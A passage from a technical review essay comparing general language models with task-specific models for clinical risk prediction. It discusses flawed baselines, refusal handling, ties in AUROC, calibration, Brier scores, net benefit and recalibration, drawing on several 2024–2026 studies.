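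The population probably explains part of the gap. Gupta and colleagues included all hospital admissions, many of them for people at very low risk, who are easy to rank below those who died. The prompts in *ClinicRealm* describe records from intensive care, where nearly everyone is seriously ill. When predicting death in intensive care, Gupta and colleagues' XGBoost model scored 0.817, which is 0.05 lower than its score on all admissions. The two tasks also differed in outcome and prediction time, so this drop is only a rough guide to the effect of the population.

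Having only seventeen variables does not by itself explain the tree models' weaker results. Every neural network in *ClinicRealm* scored above 0.91 with the same variables after training on the same 722 deaths, so the tree models failed to use information that was available.

The most likely reason for the tree models' low scores is how the data was formatted for them. A network can process the days in order, but a tree model needs one fixed row of numbers per patient, and the methods section does not explain how the daily values were turned into that row. If the row held averages over the stay, or values from the first day, it would have hidden the decline in the last days of a patient who died. All four types of tree model scored 0.712 or less, which suggests a shared cause, and the single decision tree did worse with 875 times as much data. This does not prove that the row caused the low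 scores, but it is a good reason not to treat 0.646 as the best XGBoost can do on such records.

Two programs of the same type can also differ widely in one experiment. CatBoost and XGBoost both build boosted trees, but when trained on ten patients from the COVID-19 records, CatBoost scored 0.994 and XGBoost 0.627. XGBoost's default settings may be responsible, since at the start of training they require about four patients in each final branch of a tree, which allows very few splits when there are only ten patients. GPT-4o scored 0.968, so it would have beaten XGBoost by 0.34 and lost to CatBoost by 0.03.

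A comparison should therefore include several kinds of task-specific model, each tuned with similar effort, and use the strongest as the main opponent. Researchers should choose that opponent by its performance on validation patients. If they pick the best of 11 models by test score, luck inflates the baseline's result, just as it does when they pick the best of many language models that way.

### Scores that suggest something broke

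The language model can also be the weak opponent. Raval, Pandit and Upadhyay (2026), in *LLM is Not All You Need*, compared conventional models with Gemini 2.5 Flash and fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 on two tables of patient data and two sets of images. They concluded that established machine-learning models remain the most dependable choice. Some of the scores they report are too low or too high to reflect ability alone.

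One task was to sort survey responses into 12 types of mental illness. The fine-tuned Gemma, with about a billion parameters, classified 6 of 400 responses correctly, an accuracy of 0.0150. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.083, and always choosing the largest class, which held 627 of the 1,998 responses, would give about 0.31.

We can infer what probably happened from the F1 score, which for a single class is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the model's answers for that class are right) and recall (how many members of the class it finds). Suppose the model named the same rare class for all 400 people, and six of them belonged to it. For that class, precision is 0.015 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.030. F1 is 0 for every other class, so the average weighted by class size is 0.015 × 0.030, or 0.0004, which is the figure in the paper. So Gemma very probably gave everyone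 the same answer, or the evaluation software filled in a default class when it found no valid answer. In either case, the score is evidence that the set-up failed, and very little evidence of what language models can do with survey data.

Another problem is that the prompt allowed only whole numbers from 0 to 9, so if there were 12 classes, the models could never choose two of them. Elsewhere the paper gives the number of classes as ten. Gemini used the same prompt with one example per class and scored 0.2807, which is also below the score from always choosing the largest class.

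Raval and colleagues trained for only one pass through the mental-health data. On their other table, which concerned diabetes, Gemma's accuracy rose from 0.666 after one pass to 0.835 after ten. That was higher than logistic regression's 0.773, but logistic regression still had the better AUROC, at 0.836 against 0.799. They did not try longer training on the mental-health task.

Gemma's accuracy of 0.666 looked moderate but was poor. Together with an F1 of 0.0887, it implies that Gemma correctly identified only nine people with diabetes in a test set of 554, and that most of its correct answers were "no diabetes".

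On the same diabetes data, LightGBM had an accuracy of 0.9982, or one mistake in 554 people. Nobody can diagnose diabetes that reliably from the eight simple measurements it used, such as glucose, age and body-mass index. Raval and colleagues mention possible leakage, and duplicated patients are a likely source. The well-known version of this dataset has 768 people, but their file had 2,768 records. If many of those are copies, a random split puts the same people in both training and test sets, and a tree model can memorise their diagnoses. Logistic regression fits only one weight per measurement and can't memorise individuals, which would explain why its accuracy was only 0.773.

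Readers can also use arithmetic to check whether every model was tested on the same patients. LightGBM's accuracy on the mental-health task was 0.9866. With 400 test patients, 394 correct answers give 0.9850 and 395 give 0.9875, so the figure must come from a different number of patients or from an average of several runs.

Gemini matched a conventional model on only one task, sorting chest images into five classes, and the baseline there was weak. Raval and colleagues took a ResNet-50 image network, left most of it unchanged, and trained only a new final part on 560 images. The network classified 77 of 160 test images correctly, and Gemini classified 78. Both did better than chance, which would give 32, but both got fewer than half right, so the result shows only that Gemini matched a lightly trained network.

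### Home advantage

The hospital that supplies the test data can also help or hurt a specialist model. CLMBR-T, a foundation model for patient records, was trained on records from Stanford, which also supplied the EHRSHOT benchmark. That may give it an advantage on EHRSHOT that it lacks on MIMIC-IV, which comes from a different hospital.

Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, tested it in its original setting. Their method uses a general model to prepare each record for a small classifier. GPT5-Mini first reads the records of 40 varied patients, half of whom had the outcome, and writes a checklist of facts that matter for the task. It then fills in the checklist for every patient, and a logistic regression predicts the outcome from an embedding of the completed checklist, as in the Hegselmann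 study. In a second version, GPT5-Mini skips the checklist and writes a short assessment of each patient's risk factors.

| Input to the logistic regression | AUROC, 10 patients per class | AUROC, all training patients |
|---|---|---|
| CLMBR-T's summary of the codes | About 0.60 | 0.725 |
| Checklist filled in by GPT5-Mini | 0.649 | 0.763 |
| Assessment written by GPT5-Mini | 0.701 | 0.772 |

The scores are averages over the 15 EHRSHOT tasks. CLMBR-T scored lower than the general model at both sizes, and neither missing codes nor an unfamiliar hospital can explain the gap, so the result is stronger evidence for the general model than a higher score in MIMIC-IV would be. The classifier still learned from labelled patients, so the result does not show that prompting alone would outperform CLMBR-T.

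When CLMBR-T was run on MIMIC-IV, which comes from a different hospital than its training data, it could use only the 79.4% of events that map to its vocabulary. Gupta and colleagues could not run it on British primary-care records, which contain more than 241,000 different codes, because they found no mapping for those codes.

CLMBR-T's performance in MIMIC-IV depended on how it was adapted. With the model unchanged and only a logistic regression trained on its output, it scored 0.708 for 30-day readmission, below XGBoost's 0.742. Fine-tuning the whole model raised the score to 0.762. For hospital mortality, fine-tuning raised it from 0.881 to 0.915, compared with 0.868 for XGBoost. The fine-tuned model therefore beat XGBoost on both tasks, even though it was missing a fifth of the events and XGBoost had all the codes.

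These results slightly weaken the evidence from CLMBR-T's loss at its own hospital. Demirel and colleagues used the model without fine-tuning, which was the weaker method in MIMIC-IV. Neither study tested CLMBR-T in its strongest setup, fine-tuned and at its own hospital.

The Mistral-7B model that came first in the Gupta study had the opposite advantage, because its further pretraining used MIMIC-IV histories. Researchers could remove this advantage by pretraining both models on the same patients' data, to see which design learns better from it. Alternatively, they could test both at a third hospital whose data neither model was trained on, to see which finished model performs better in a new setting.

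### Copied scores and older models

Rerunning every baseline takes time, so researchers sometimes copy its score from an earlier paper. This is safe only if the earlier paper used a matching test set. For example, XGBoost has reported scores of both 0.646 and 0.868 for in-hospital mortality in MIMIC-IV, so a new model that scores 0.80 would look excellent or poor depending on which score was copied.

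Demirel and colleagues reran their baselines because they tested on a subset of EHRSHOT, and CLMBR-T's published scores, which come from the full benchmark, would not have been comparable. They used a subset to limit the cost, since some of their methods call a language model for every patient.

Zhu and colleagues reused their preprint's scores for GPT-4o and AdaCare in the published paper and added models that they ran in September 2025. Reusing the scores is fair because the test patients did not change, but it puts general models of different ages in one table.

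A general model's age matters because new versions appear much faster than papers. *ClinicRealm* came out in April 2026 but reports language-model runs from April and September 2025. The Gupta study is newer, since it cites work from July 2026, but the only model that Gupta and colleagues prompted without training was the small Mistral-7B.

Newer models do not always score higher, however. On the coded MIMIC-IV records, GPT-5 scored 0.813 for mortality, below GPT-4o's 0.860. With 17 deaths, the difference may be due to chance, but the scores show no sign of steady progress on this task. Task-specific models can also be out of date, such as AdaCare, which dates from 2019.

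### What counts as a specialist?

*ClinicRealm* uses "specialized" for both AdaCare and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a language model with extra medical training. On coded mortality, AdaCare scored 0.943, while HuatuoGPT-o1-7B scored 0.732 at best in the preprint. GPT-4o scored below AdaCare but above HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, so any claim that general models beat specialized ones should specify which specialized models it means.

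The best-known recent headline of this kind concerns OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products that doctors use to look up answers to medical questions. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) first compared them with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Nature Medicine* published a revised study in June 2026 that used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All three outperformed both products.

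Both products are built on language models, as TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* says, but Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, reported the result under a headline about "specialized small language models". The designs are proprietary, so nobody outside the companies knows how large the models are. The study included no small predictive network, and no system estimated a patient's risk. It compares two kinds of chatbot, so it provides no evidence on whether GPT-5.2 could replace AdaCare or XGBoost.

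The evaluation had three parts. The first was 500 questions from MedQA, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The second was 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The third was 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had put to the hospital's own GPT service. Twelve US physicians marked the answers to these 100 questions without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

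EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the benchmark scores, and the journal's *Peer Review File* gives the physicians' marks. Gemini scored highest on MedQA with 97.4%, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate.

| System | HealthBench | Physicians' mean mark, clinical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 |
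| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overviews | – | 3.27 |

The reviewers objected mainly to HealthBench. OpenAI had created the test, an OpenAI model was the only grader in the first version, and an OpenAI model scored highest. Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the grader with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the three general models under test. They also added the clinical questions, which had never been public, so they could not have been in any model's training data. After a second round of criticism, they agreed that the physicians' grades should be the main evidence and HealthBench supplementary.

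All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the two products, but they agreed much less about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was only 0.10 to 0.20, though most disagreements were by one point. The systems did not differ significantly in harmful content or invented facts. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with a mean of 2.84, which the researchers interpreted as a weakness in communication rather than knowledge.

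UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, while the general models refused 1% to 3%, so its mean mark of 3.17 depends heavily on how refusals are scored. If refusals always received the lowest mark, 1, the answers it did give would average (3.17 − 0.19) / 0.81, or 3.68, about level with the general models. Its lower mean would then come from the questions it didn't answer, and a doctor might prefer a tool that declines to answer over one that guesses.

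The source of the questions may also have helped the general models. Clinicians had chosen to put these questions to a GPT chatbot, and they may take other questions to a reference tool. For *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak (2026) interviewed Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research centre and had no part in the study. Rodman uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. The models might have ranked differently on a sample of drug-dose questions.

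Another objection was that the two kinds of system ran under different conditions. The researchers queried the general models through programming interfaces, with web search on, but typed the questions for the clinical products into a browser because, they said, those products have no such interface. They declined one reviewer's suggestion to match the length or format of the answers, because layout is part of what a doctor gets from each product. This comparison is reasonable for a hospital choosing between finished products, but it can't show whether medical specialization itself helps or hurts.

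The researchers used the general models in February 2026. For the clinical products, they list both February 2026 and an earlier date, which is September 2025 for OpenEvidence and November 2025 for UpToDate. If the earlier dates are for the two public benchmarks, the researchers compared new general models with answers from the clinical products that were several months old. The clinical questions came later, so they probably don't have this problem.

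OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged a conflict of interest, Spichak reports. The company said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing tool, and that the paper appeared after it refused. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, and the researchers have published only some of the 100 questions. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, stood by the results and said the team had disclosed its relevant interests as the rules required.

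Other tests have had the opposite result. One reviewer pointed to NOHARM, a benchmark for the safety of medical advice, on which a medical model narrowly beat the best general one. Spichak also reports that OpenEvidence came first in a later preprint with a design similar to that of the *Nature Medicine* study. The preprint's authors do not work for OpenEvidence, but the company helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who marked the answers. No tie that close has been established for the NYU team, so the preprint is weaker evidence than the *Nature Medicine* study.

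## How is a risk estimate obtained from each model and scored?

Computing AUROC requires a numerical risk estimate for every patient, whereas physicians can grade a chatbot's prose without one. A specialist classifier produces this estimate directly because its last step converts a total into a value between 0 and 1. A language model produces text, and researchers have four ways to get a risk estimate from the model. The choice of method affects the model's score, so two studies of the same language model can report different results even if neither made a mistake.

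### Four ways to get a number from a language model

The simplest way to get a risk estimate is to ask the model for a number. This works with any model, including closed ones, but the answers tend to cluster on a few values. Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, asked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b for the risk of death among intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III. The model produced only 55 different values across the whole test set, and 37% of patients got the same value.

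A second way is to ask for a one-word answer and use the probability the model assigns to each permitted word. On the same task, this gave 1,375 different values. Because "HIGH", "High" and "high" are different tokens, *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) adds up the probabilities of each answer's variants, then divides the total for "high" by the total for both answers.

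*Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, which tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, takes the probability of the returned answer and assigns the remainder to the other outcome. This shortcut gives nearly the same risk as dividing if the permitted answers hold nearly all the probability. For the hypothetical 71-year-old woman in the first section, "0" had a probability of 0.54, so the shortcut gives a risk of 0.46, while dividing gave 0.40.

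Token probabilities lose most of their value as risk estimates when the model reasons before it answers. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned first, it gave its favoured answer a probability of at least 0.9998 for every patient. Jang and colleagues found that 71.7% of its rationales ended in a verdict, such as a statement that the patient was likely to die. In those cases, the answer token only repeats the verdict.

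A third way is to sample several answers and use the share that are "yes" as the risk estimate. Demirel and colleagues sampled ten answers per patient from Qwen3-8B and GPT5-Mini. Ten answers allow only 11 possible scores, and the scores are noisy. If a model answers "yes" 30% of the time for a patient, the standard error is 0.14. The share also measures how consistently the model gives an answer rather than the patient's risk. For a patient with a 20% risk of death, a good model may answer "no" all ten times because survival is more likely. Jang and colleagues needed about 30 samples per patient before this method beat a single number stated by the model on AUPRC.

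The fourth way is to train a small classifier on the model's hidden state, its internal list of numbers for the patient. Gupta and colleagues add a marker to the end of the history and compute

risk = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state at the marker, σ is the logistic function, and w and b are weights learned from labelled patients. This method gives finely graded scores and no refusals, but it requires access to the model's hidden states and is no longer zero-shot, because it learns from labelled patients.

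*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these methods on 660 hospital patients, using Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B to detect sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure. The average AUROC was 0.509 for stated numbers and 0.499 for token probabilities, so neither did better than chance. XGBoost trained on the models' embeddings did best, and for sepsis it nearly matched XGBoost trained on the original data. Both language models are old, so this is weak evidence about how well current models estimate risk.

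Token probabilities do better at predicting whether a model's answer is correct. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, they did this for GPT-4o's exam answers with an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.70 for the model's stated confidence. This result may not carry over to risk estimates, because a model's confidence in its answer is not the same as a patient's risk.

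### What ties do to AUROC

Suppose a model has finely graded scores for five patients, and a second version of it rounds them to one decimal place.

| Patient | Outcome | Exact score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Died | 0.34 | 0.3 |
| G | Died | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| H | Survived | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| I | Survived | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| J | Survived | 0.06 | 0.1 |

With the exact scores, five of the six pairs of a patient who died and one who survived are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Rounding the scores ties F with H and G with I. Each tied pair counts as half, so three correct pairs and two ties give four out of six, and the AUROC falls to 0.67.

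Rounding can also raise the AUROC by tying a pair that was in the wrong order, but a model that ranks better than chance has more correctly ordered pairs than wrongly ordered ones. The AUROC also depends on how the evaluation software counts ties. The rounded scores would get 0.50 if ties counted as errors and 0.83 if they counted as correct.

Ties are also a practical problem. If 40 patients share the highest score and a nurse has time to see ten, the nurse cannot use the score to choose among them.

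### Refusals and malformed answers

A language model may output a refusal, or a word such as "moderate", instead of a numerical risk. Dropping the affected patients means each model is scored on a different test set. *ClinicRealm* instead assigns them a default risk of 0.5, which is ten times the average risk if the outcome affects 5% of patients.

When a model gives no valid answer, a fairer rule is to retry once and then use the outcome's frequency in the training data as the estimate. The researcher should set this rule before the test, report how many answers needed it, and repeat the analysis on only the patients for whom every model gave a valid answer. If the two analyses disagree, the missing answers affect the result. If a hospital would use a tree model whenever the language model refused, the researcher should score that combination.

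Refusals have little effect on the results of some studies. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* compares a GPT and a Gemini model with conventional models. Gemini gave no valid probability for 4 of the 2,186 students in the test set, and restricting the analysis to students with valid answers from all four models barely changed the results. The prompt can change the refusal rate. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* measures how often four chatbots give no number when a patient asks what a phrase about risk means, then repeats the test with a system message that requires a number.

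### Calibration and the Brier score

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged, but a doctor who treats patients above a 20% risk would then treat fewer people. That doctor needs a calibrated model, one for which about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome.

To draw a calibration curve, a researcher groups patients by predicted risk and plots each group's observed frequency against its average prediction. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean that the model overestimates risk. The expected calibration error summarises the gaps:

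ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × |observed frequency in g − average prediction in g|

Here n_g is the number of patients in group g, and n is the total.

A low calibration error does not make a model useful. In the Gao study, the token probabilities fell between 0.323 and 0.337 whatever the patient's condition. Mistral's calibration error was 0.07 for sepsis, which 43% of patients had, but 0.21 for heart failure, which 11% had. The difference is mostly because 43% is closer to one third than 11% is. For sepsis, these nearly constant predictions had a lower calibration error than XGBoost's 0.09.

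The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better, and predicting 50% for everyone always gives 0.25. If all patients in a group have the same predicted risk, the score splits into three parts:

Brier = Σ (n_g / n)(p_g − o_g)² − Σ (n_g / n)(o_g − π)² + π(1 − π)

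Here p_g is the group's predicted risk, o_g its observed frequency and π the frequency in all patients. The first part measures miscalibration. The second measures how well the model separates high-risk from low-risk groups, and better separation improves the score. The third, π(1 − π), depends only on how common the outcome is and equals the score of a model that predicts π for everyone. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with this value.

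### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against boosted trees

Most studies of clinical language models focus on ranking and pay little attention to calibration, according to *CURA* (2026). *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees on two tasks.

The first task was to predict whether a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would go home within 24 hours. The inputs were 15 measures from logs of the record system and details such as age, race and insurance type. The second task was to predict whether a patient in MIMIC-IV's emergency data would be transferred to intensive care within 24 hours, using triage information and earlier hospital visits. The first dataset had 28,880 records and the second had 393,576. Brown and colleagues gave the language models a random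 1,500 from each.

Each language model was prompted for a prediction and the likelihood that it was correct. A second version of the prompt added five labelled examples, chosen where possible from similar patients. The tree-based model was CatBoost with default settings, always tested on records left out of its training.

| Model | Discharge, AUROC | Discharge, Brier | Intensive care, AUROC | Intensive care, Brier |
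|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-3.5 with examples | 0.512 | 0.477 | 0.608 | 0.078 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4 with examples | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| Boosted trees | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |

The trees did better on every measure. Their very narrow confidence interval on the emergency task suggests that Brown and colleagues scored them on the full dataset, so the comparison was not perfectly matched. Brown and colleagues also coded missing numbers as −1, which a tree model can learn to recognise but a prompted model may treat as a measurement. Neither problem is likely to explain an AUROC gap of 0.29.

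The Brier scores for intensive care are misleading on their own. GPT-3.5's 0.060 looks close to the trees' 0.042 and far better than GPT-4's 0.219, yet GPT-3.5 ranked patients almost at random. The explanation is that few patients go to intensive care. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking emergency department prediction models with machine learning*, counted transfers within 12 hours in the same database and found 24,607 in 441,437 visits, or 5.57%. The rate within 24 hours is probably a little higher, but 5.57% is close enough to check the scores:

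- Predicting 0% for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.0557.
- Predicting 5.57% for everyone gives 0.0557 × 0.9443 = 0.0526.
- Predicting 46.4% for everyone gives about 0.219.

GPT-3.5 therefore scored about as well as a model that always predicts a risk near zero, and slightly worse than one that always predicts the average. GPT-4 ranked patients better, but its risk estimates were so inaccurate that its Brier score was the same as that of a model that predicts about 46% for everyone. Adding examples to GPT-3.5's prompt improved its AUROC from 0.517 to 0.608 but worsened its Brier score. On the discharge task, GPT-4's Brier score of 0.251 was no better than that of a model that predicts 50% for everyone.

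A newer model, GPT-5.1, had mixed results on the same check. Jang and colleagues asked it to state risks on two public datasets. For death in hospital, which affected 14.2% of patients, its Brier score was 0.103, better than the 0.122 from a constant prediction. For sepsis within six hours, which affected 4.0%, its Brier score was 0.084, worse than the 0.039 from a constant prediction, although its AUROC was 0.722.

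Brown and colleagues also tested what happens when a hospital hides personal details before sending data to an outside company. They grouped demographic details into broader and broader categories, then removed them entirely. The trees' AUROC changed by at most 0.003. GPT-4's varied by about 0.03 with no clear trend, and it was higher with slightly broader categories than with the original data. The largest effect was on GPT-4 with examples, whose AUROC for intensive care fell from 0.610 to 0.530 when all demographic details were removed.

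To measure fairness, Brown and colleagues compared error rates and the share of positive predictions across groups defined by race, sex and age. GPT-4 without examples was significantly fairer than the trees in all 12 comparisons. With examples it was fairer in 10, and GPT-3.5 without examples was fairer in 6. But a model that gives everyone the same prediction gets a perfect score on both measures, so GPT-4 may have scored better partly because it was bad at telling patients apart. Brown and colleagues doubt that fairness can justify using such a poor predictor.

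These results come from two old models. Some of the same researchers later tested GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash at two hospitals and reported AUROCs much closer to those of trained models (Liu, Brown and colleagues, 2026, *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*). They assessed ranking, data needs, cost and invented facts, but not calibration.

### Net benefit

Neither AUROC nor the Brier score takes into account what a hospital will do with a prediction. Net benefit does, by counting the correct alerts and subtracting a penalty for the false ones:

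net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of flagged patients who have the outcome, FP is the number who don't, and t is the risk above which staff would act. A threshold of 0.2 means staff would accept four false alarms to catch one true case, so each false alarm subtracts a quarter as much from net benefit as each true case caught adds. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero.

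Suppose two models score the same 1,000 patients, of whom 100 die. Each model sorts them into three risk groups.

| Group | Language model's risk | Deaths / survivors | Tree model's risk | Deaths / survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.70 | 60 / 100 | 0.33 | 50 / 100 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 30 / 300 | 0.08 | 25 / 300 |
| Low | 0.10 | 10 / 500 | 0.05 | 25 / 500 |

The language model has the higher AUROC (0.81 against 0.72), but at a threshold of 0.2 it flags both its high and middle groups, which contain 90 deaths and 400 survivors. Its net benefit is 0.090 − 0.400 × 0.25 = −0.010, so the hospital would do better to flag nobody. The tree model flags only its high group, for a net benefit of 0.050 − 0.100 × 0.25 = 0.025.

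The language model has a lower net benefit than the tree model because its predicted risks are too high. It predicts a 40% risk of death for its middle group, but 9% die. If the hospital corrected the predictions to match the observed death rates, the language model would flag only its high group, and its net benefit would rise to 0.060 − 0.025 = 0.035, above the tree model's.

A shared threshold compares two models' decisions fairly only when it represents the same risk for both, and their risk scores can be on very different scales. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, a study of deaths in intensive care after a brain haemorrhage, the best thresholds for the language models ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, while XGBoost's was far below 0.5. Using 0.5 for both made the language models look oversensitive, with many false alarms.

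### Can local data repair the estimates?

The usual repair is Platt scaling, also known as logistic recalibration. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) gives it as

logit(corrected risk) = a + b × logit(original risk)

where logit(p) is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A researcher estimates a and b from patients whose outcomes are known. The intercept a moves all the risks up or down, and the slope b spreads them out or pulls them together. If the original risks are perfectly calibrated, a is 0 and b is 1. A slope below 1 means that the original risks were too extreme.

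Both general-purpose and task-specific models can need recalibration. In the study of university students, Gemini's calibration intercept on the test set was −1.21, so a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to an actual risk of about 23%. Logistic regression was further off, with an intercept of −1.39. It had a higher AUROC than the GPT model (0.844 against 0.818) but a worse Brier score (0.174 against 0.157).

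*MedJev* (2026), which evaluates a medical model of the same name, has the clearest test on a language model. The model's average predicted risk of death in hospital was 31.2%, but only 2.6% of patients died. Its calibration error of 0.286 equals the gap between those two figures, so it overestimated the risk in essentially every group. Recalibration on labelled patients cut the error to 0.007 and left the AUROC unchanged. The error after recalibration was also low for long stays (0.027), readmission (0.024) and admission from the emergency department (0.041). But the correction for one benchmark did not reliably work on another.

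Moving a model to a new hospital can cause the same problem. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) tests a specialist model trained on balanced classes, which inflates its predicted risks. On patients from other US hospitals, its Brier score was 0.174, worse than the 0.105 for a constant prediction. Platt scaling fitted on MIMIC-IV patients lowered the score to 0.088. The calibration slope at the other hospitals was still 0.72, so the risks remained too extreme and each new hospital would need its own correction.

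The choice of recalibration method can also affect the AUROC. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps patients in the same order. Isotonic regression is more flexible, but it fits a step function and can give the same risk to patients who had different scores. In *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026), which tests a record foundation model, these ties lowered the AUROC for dementia.

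So recalibrating on local data can correct a language model's risk estimates if the model already ranks patients well, but it can't add information that the scores lack. After recalibration, GPT-4's risk estimates in the emergency task would mostly be close to the average, and its Brier score would probably be only slightly lower than that from predicting the same risk for every patient.

Recalibration needs less data than training a new model because it estimates only two numbers, but the data must include patients with the outcome. In *Pinocchio* (2026), which is not about medicine, 100 labelled examples were enough to improve the calibration of several models. In the two hospitals studied by Liu and colleagues, about 1% of emergency visits led to the outcome, so 100 visits would include about one case. A hospital would need thousands of past visits to estimate the correction well, and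 would have to recheck it whenever the developer changed the model.

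## Which predicts better from coded and numerical records?

When a hospital has thousands of past patients with known outcomes, a small model trained on those outcomes predicts much better from coded records than a general model that receives only instructions. The gap nearly disappears when researchers train a small classifier on the general model's embeddings. In one large study, researchers trained the general model itself and it predicted better than a tree model, although part of its lead came from laboratory values that the tree model did not receive.

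### Instructions only

*ClinicalBench* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with traditional machine learning at predicting death, length of stay and readmission, and found that the language models did not predict better. *GLoC-EHR* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reused the *ClinicalBench* instruction on MIMIC-IV with two general models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.3-70B. The models predicted death in hospital and a stay of more than seven days from the first 24 hours of admission, and readmission within 30 days from the whole admission. The test set had 6,804 admissions for the first two outcomes and 7,566 for readmission.

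Each general model received a list of event names, newest first and without repeats, cut at 8,192 tokens. The model answered 1 or 0, and Shin and Kim used the probabilities of the two digits as the score. They also ran a version in which the model reasoned step by step before answering.

| Model (AUROC) | Death | Long stay | Readmission | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, zero-shot | 0.814 | 0.606 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
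| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning first | 0.549 | 0.536 | 0.505 | 0.530 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, zero-shot | 0.827 | 0.639 | 0.527 | 0.664 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, reasoning first | 0.678 | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.567 |
| LightGBM on code counts | 0.953 | 0.862 | 0.776 | 0.864 |
| EHR-BERT, fine-tuned | 0.961 | 0.870 | 0.782 | 0.871 |
| GLoC-EHR, answering directly | 0.956 | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.879 |

EHR-BERT is a record foundation model. GLoC-EHR connects a model of this kind to Qwen3-1.7B, so the language model receives a compressed version of the codes instead of a long text. Even the weakest trained model in the main comparison averaged 0.826, compared with 0.664 for Llama.

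Llama scored a respectable 0.827 for death, but its AUPRC was only 0.092, compared with 0.452 for LightGBM. For readmission, Llama's AUPRC was 0.073, hardly better than the roughly 0.069 expected by chance when 6.9% of patients return.

Both general models predicted worse when they reasoned before answering. The scoring method may be one cause, since the answer token mostly repeats a verdict the model has already written. Shin and Kim saw this in a version of GLoC-EHR trained only to imitate about 2,500 written rationales. It gave 99.8% of its answers a probability below 0.02 or above 0.98, and its average AUROC was 0.658, slightly below zero-shot Llama's. Shin and Kim then trained it further by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and citations of findings in the record. The share of extreme probabilities fell to 31%, and the AUROC rose to 0.866. So reasoning reduces accuracy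 only slightly once a model has trained on outcomes, but it's unclear how much of the zero-shot drop comes from the scoring.

Demirel and colleagues prompted a newer model, GPT5-Mini, on the 15 EHRSHOT tasks. It averaged 0.644, well below the 0.725 of CLMBR-T with a classifier trained on all the labels. GPT-4o in *ClinicRealm* and GPT-4 in the study by Brown and colleagues also performed worse than fully trained specialist models. All of these general models are small or old by the standards of December 2026, so the gap may be narrower for the strongest current ones.

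### Embeddings with a small classifier

Hegselmann and colleagues tested their method, a logistic regression on Qwen3-Embedding-8B embeddings, against CLMBR-T and boosted trees on EHRSHOT. They then repeated the comparison on 387,464 people in the UK Biobank, predicting hospitalisation, death and 23 new diagnoses within a year of recruitment.

| Input to the classifier (average AUROC) | EHRSHOT | UK Biobank |
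|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 embedding | 0.769 | 0.751 |
| CLMBR-T embedding | 0.769 | 0.736 |
| Both embeddings joined | 0.788 | – |
| Counts, with boosted trees | 0.777 | 0.708 |

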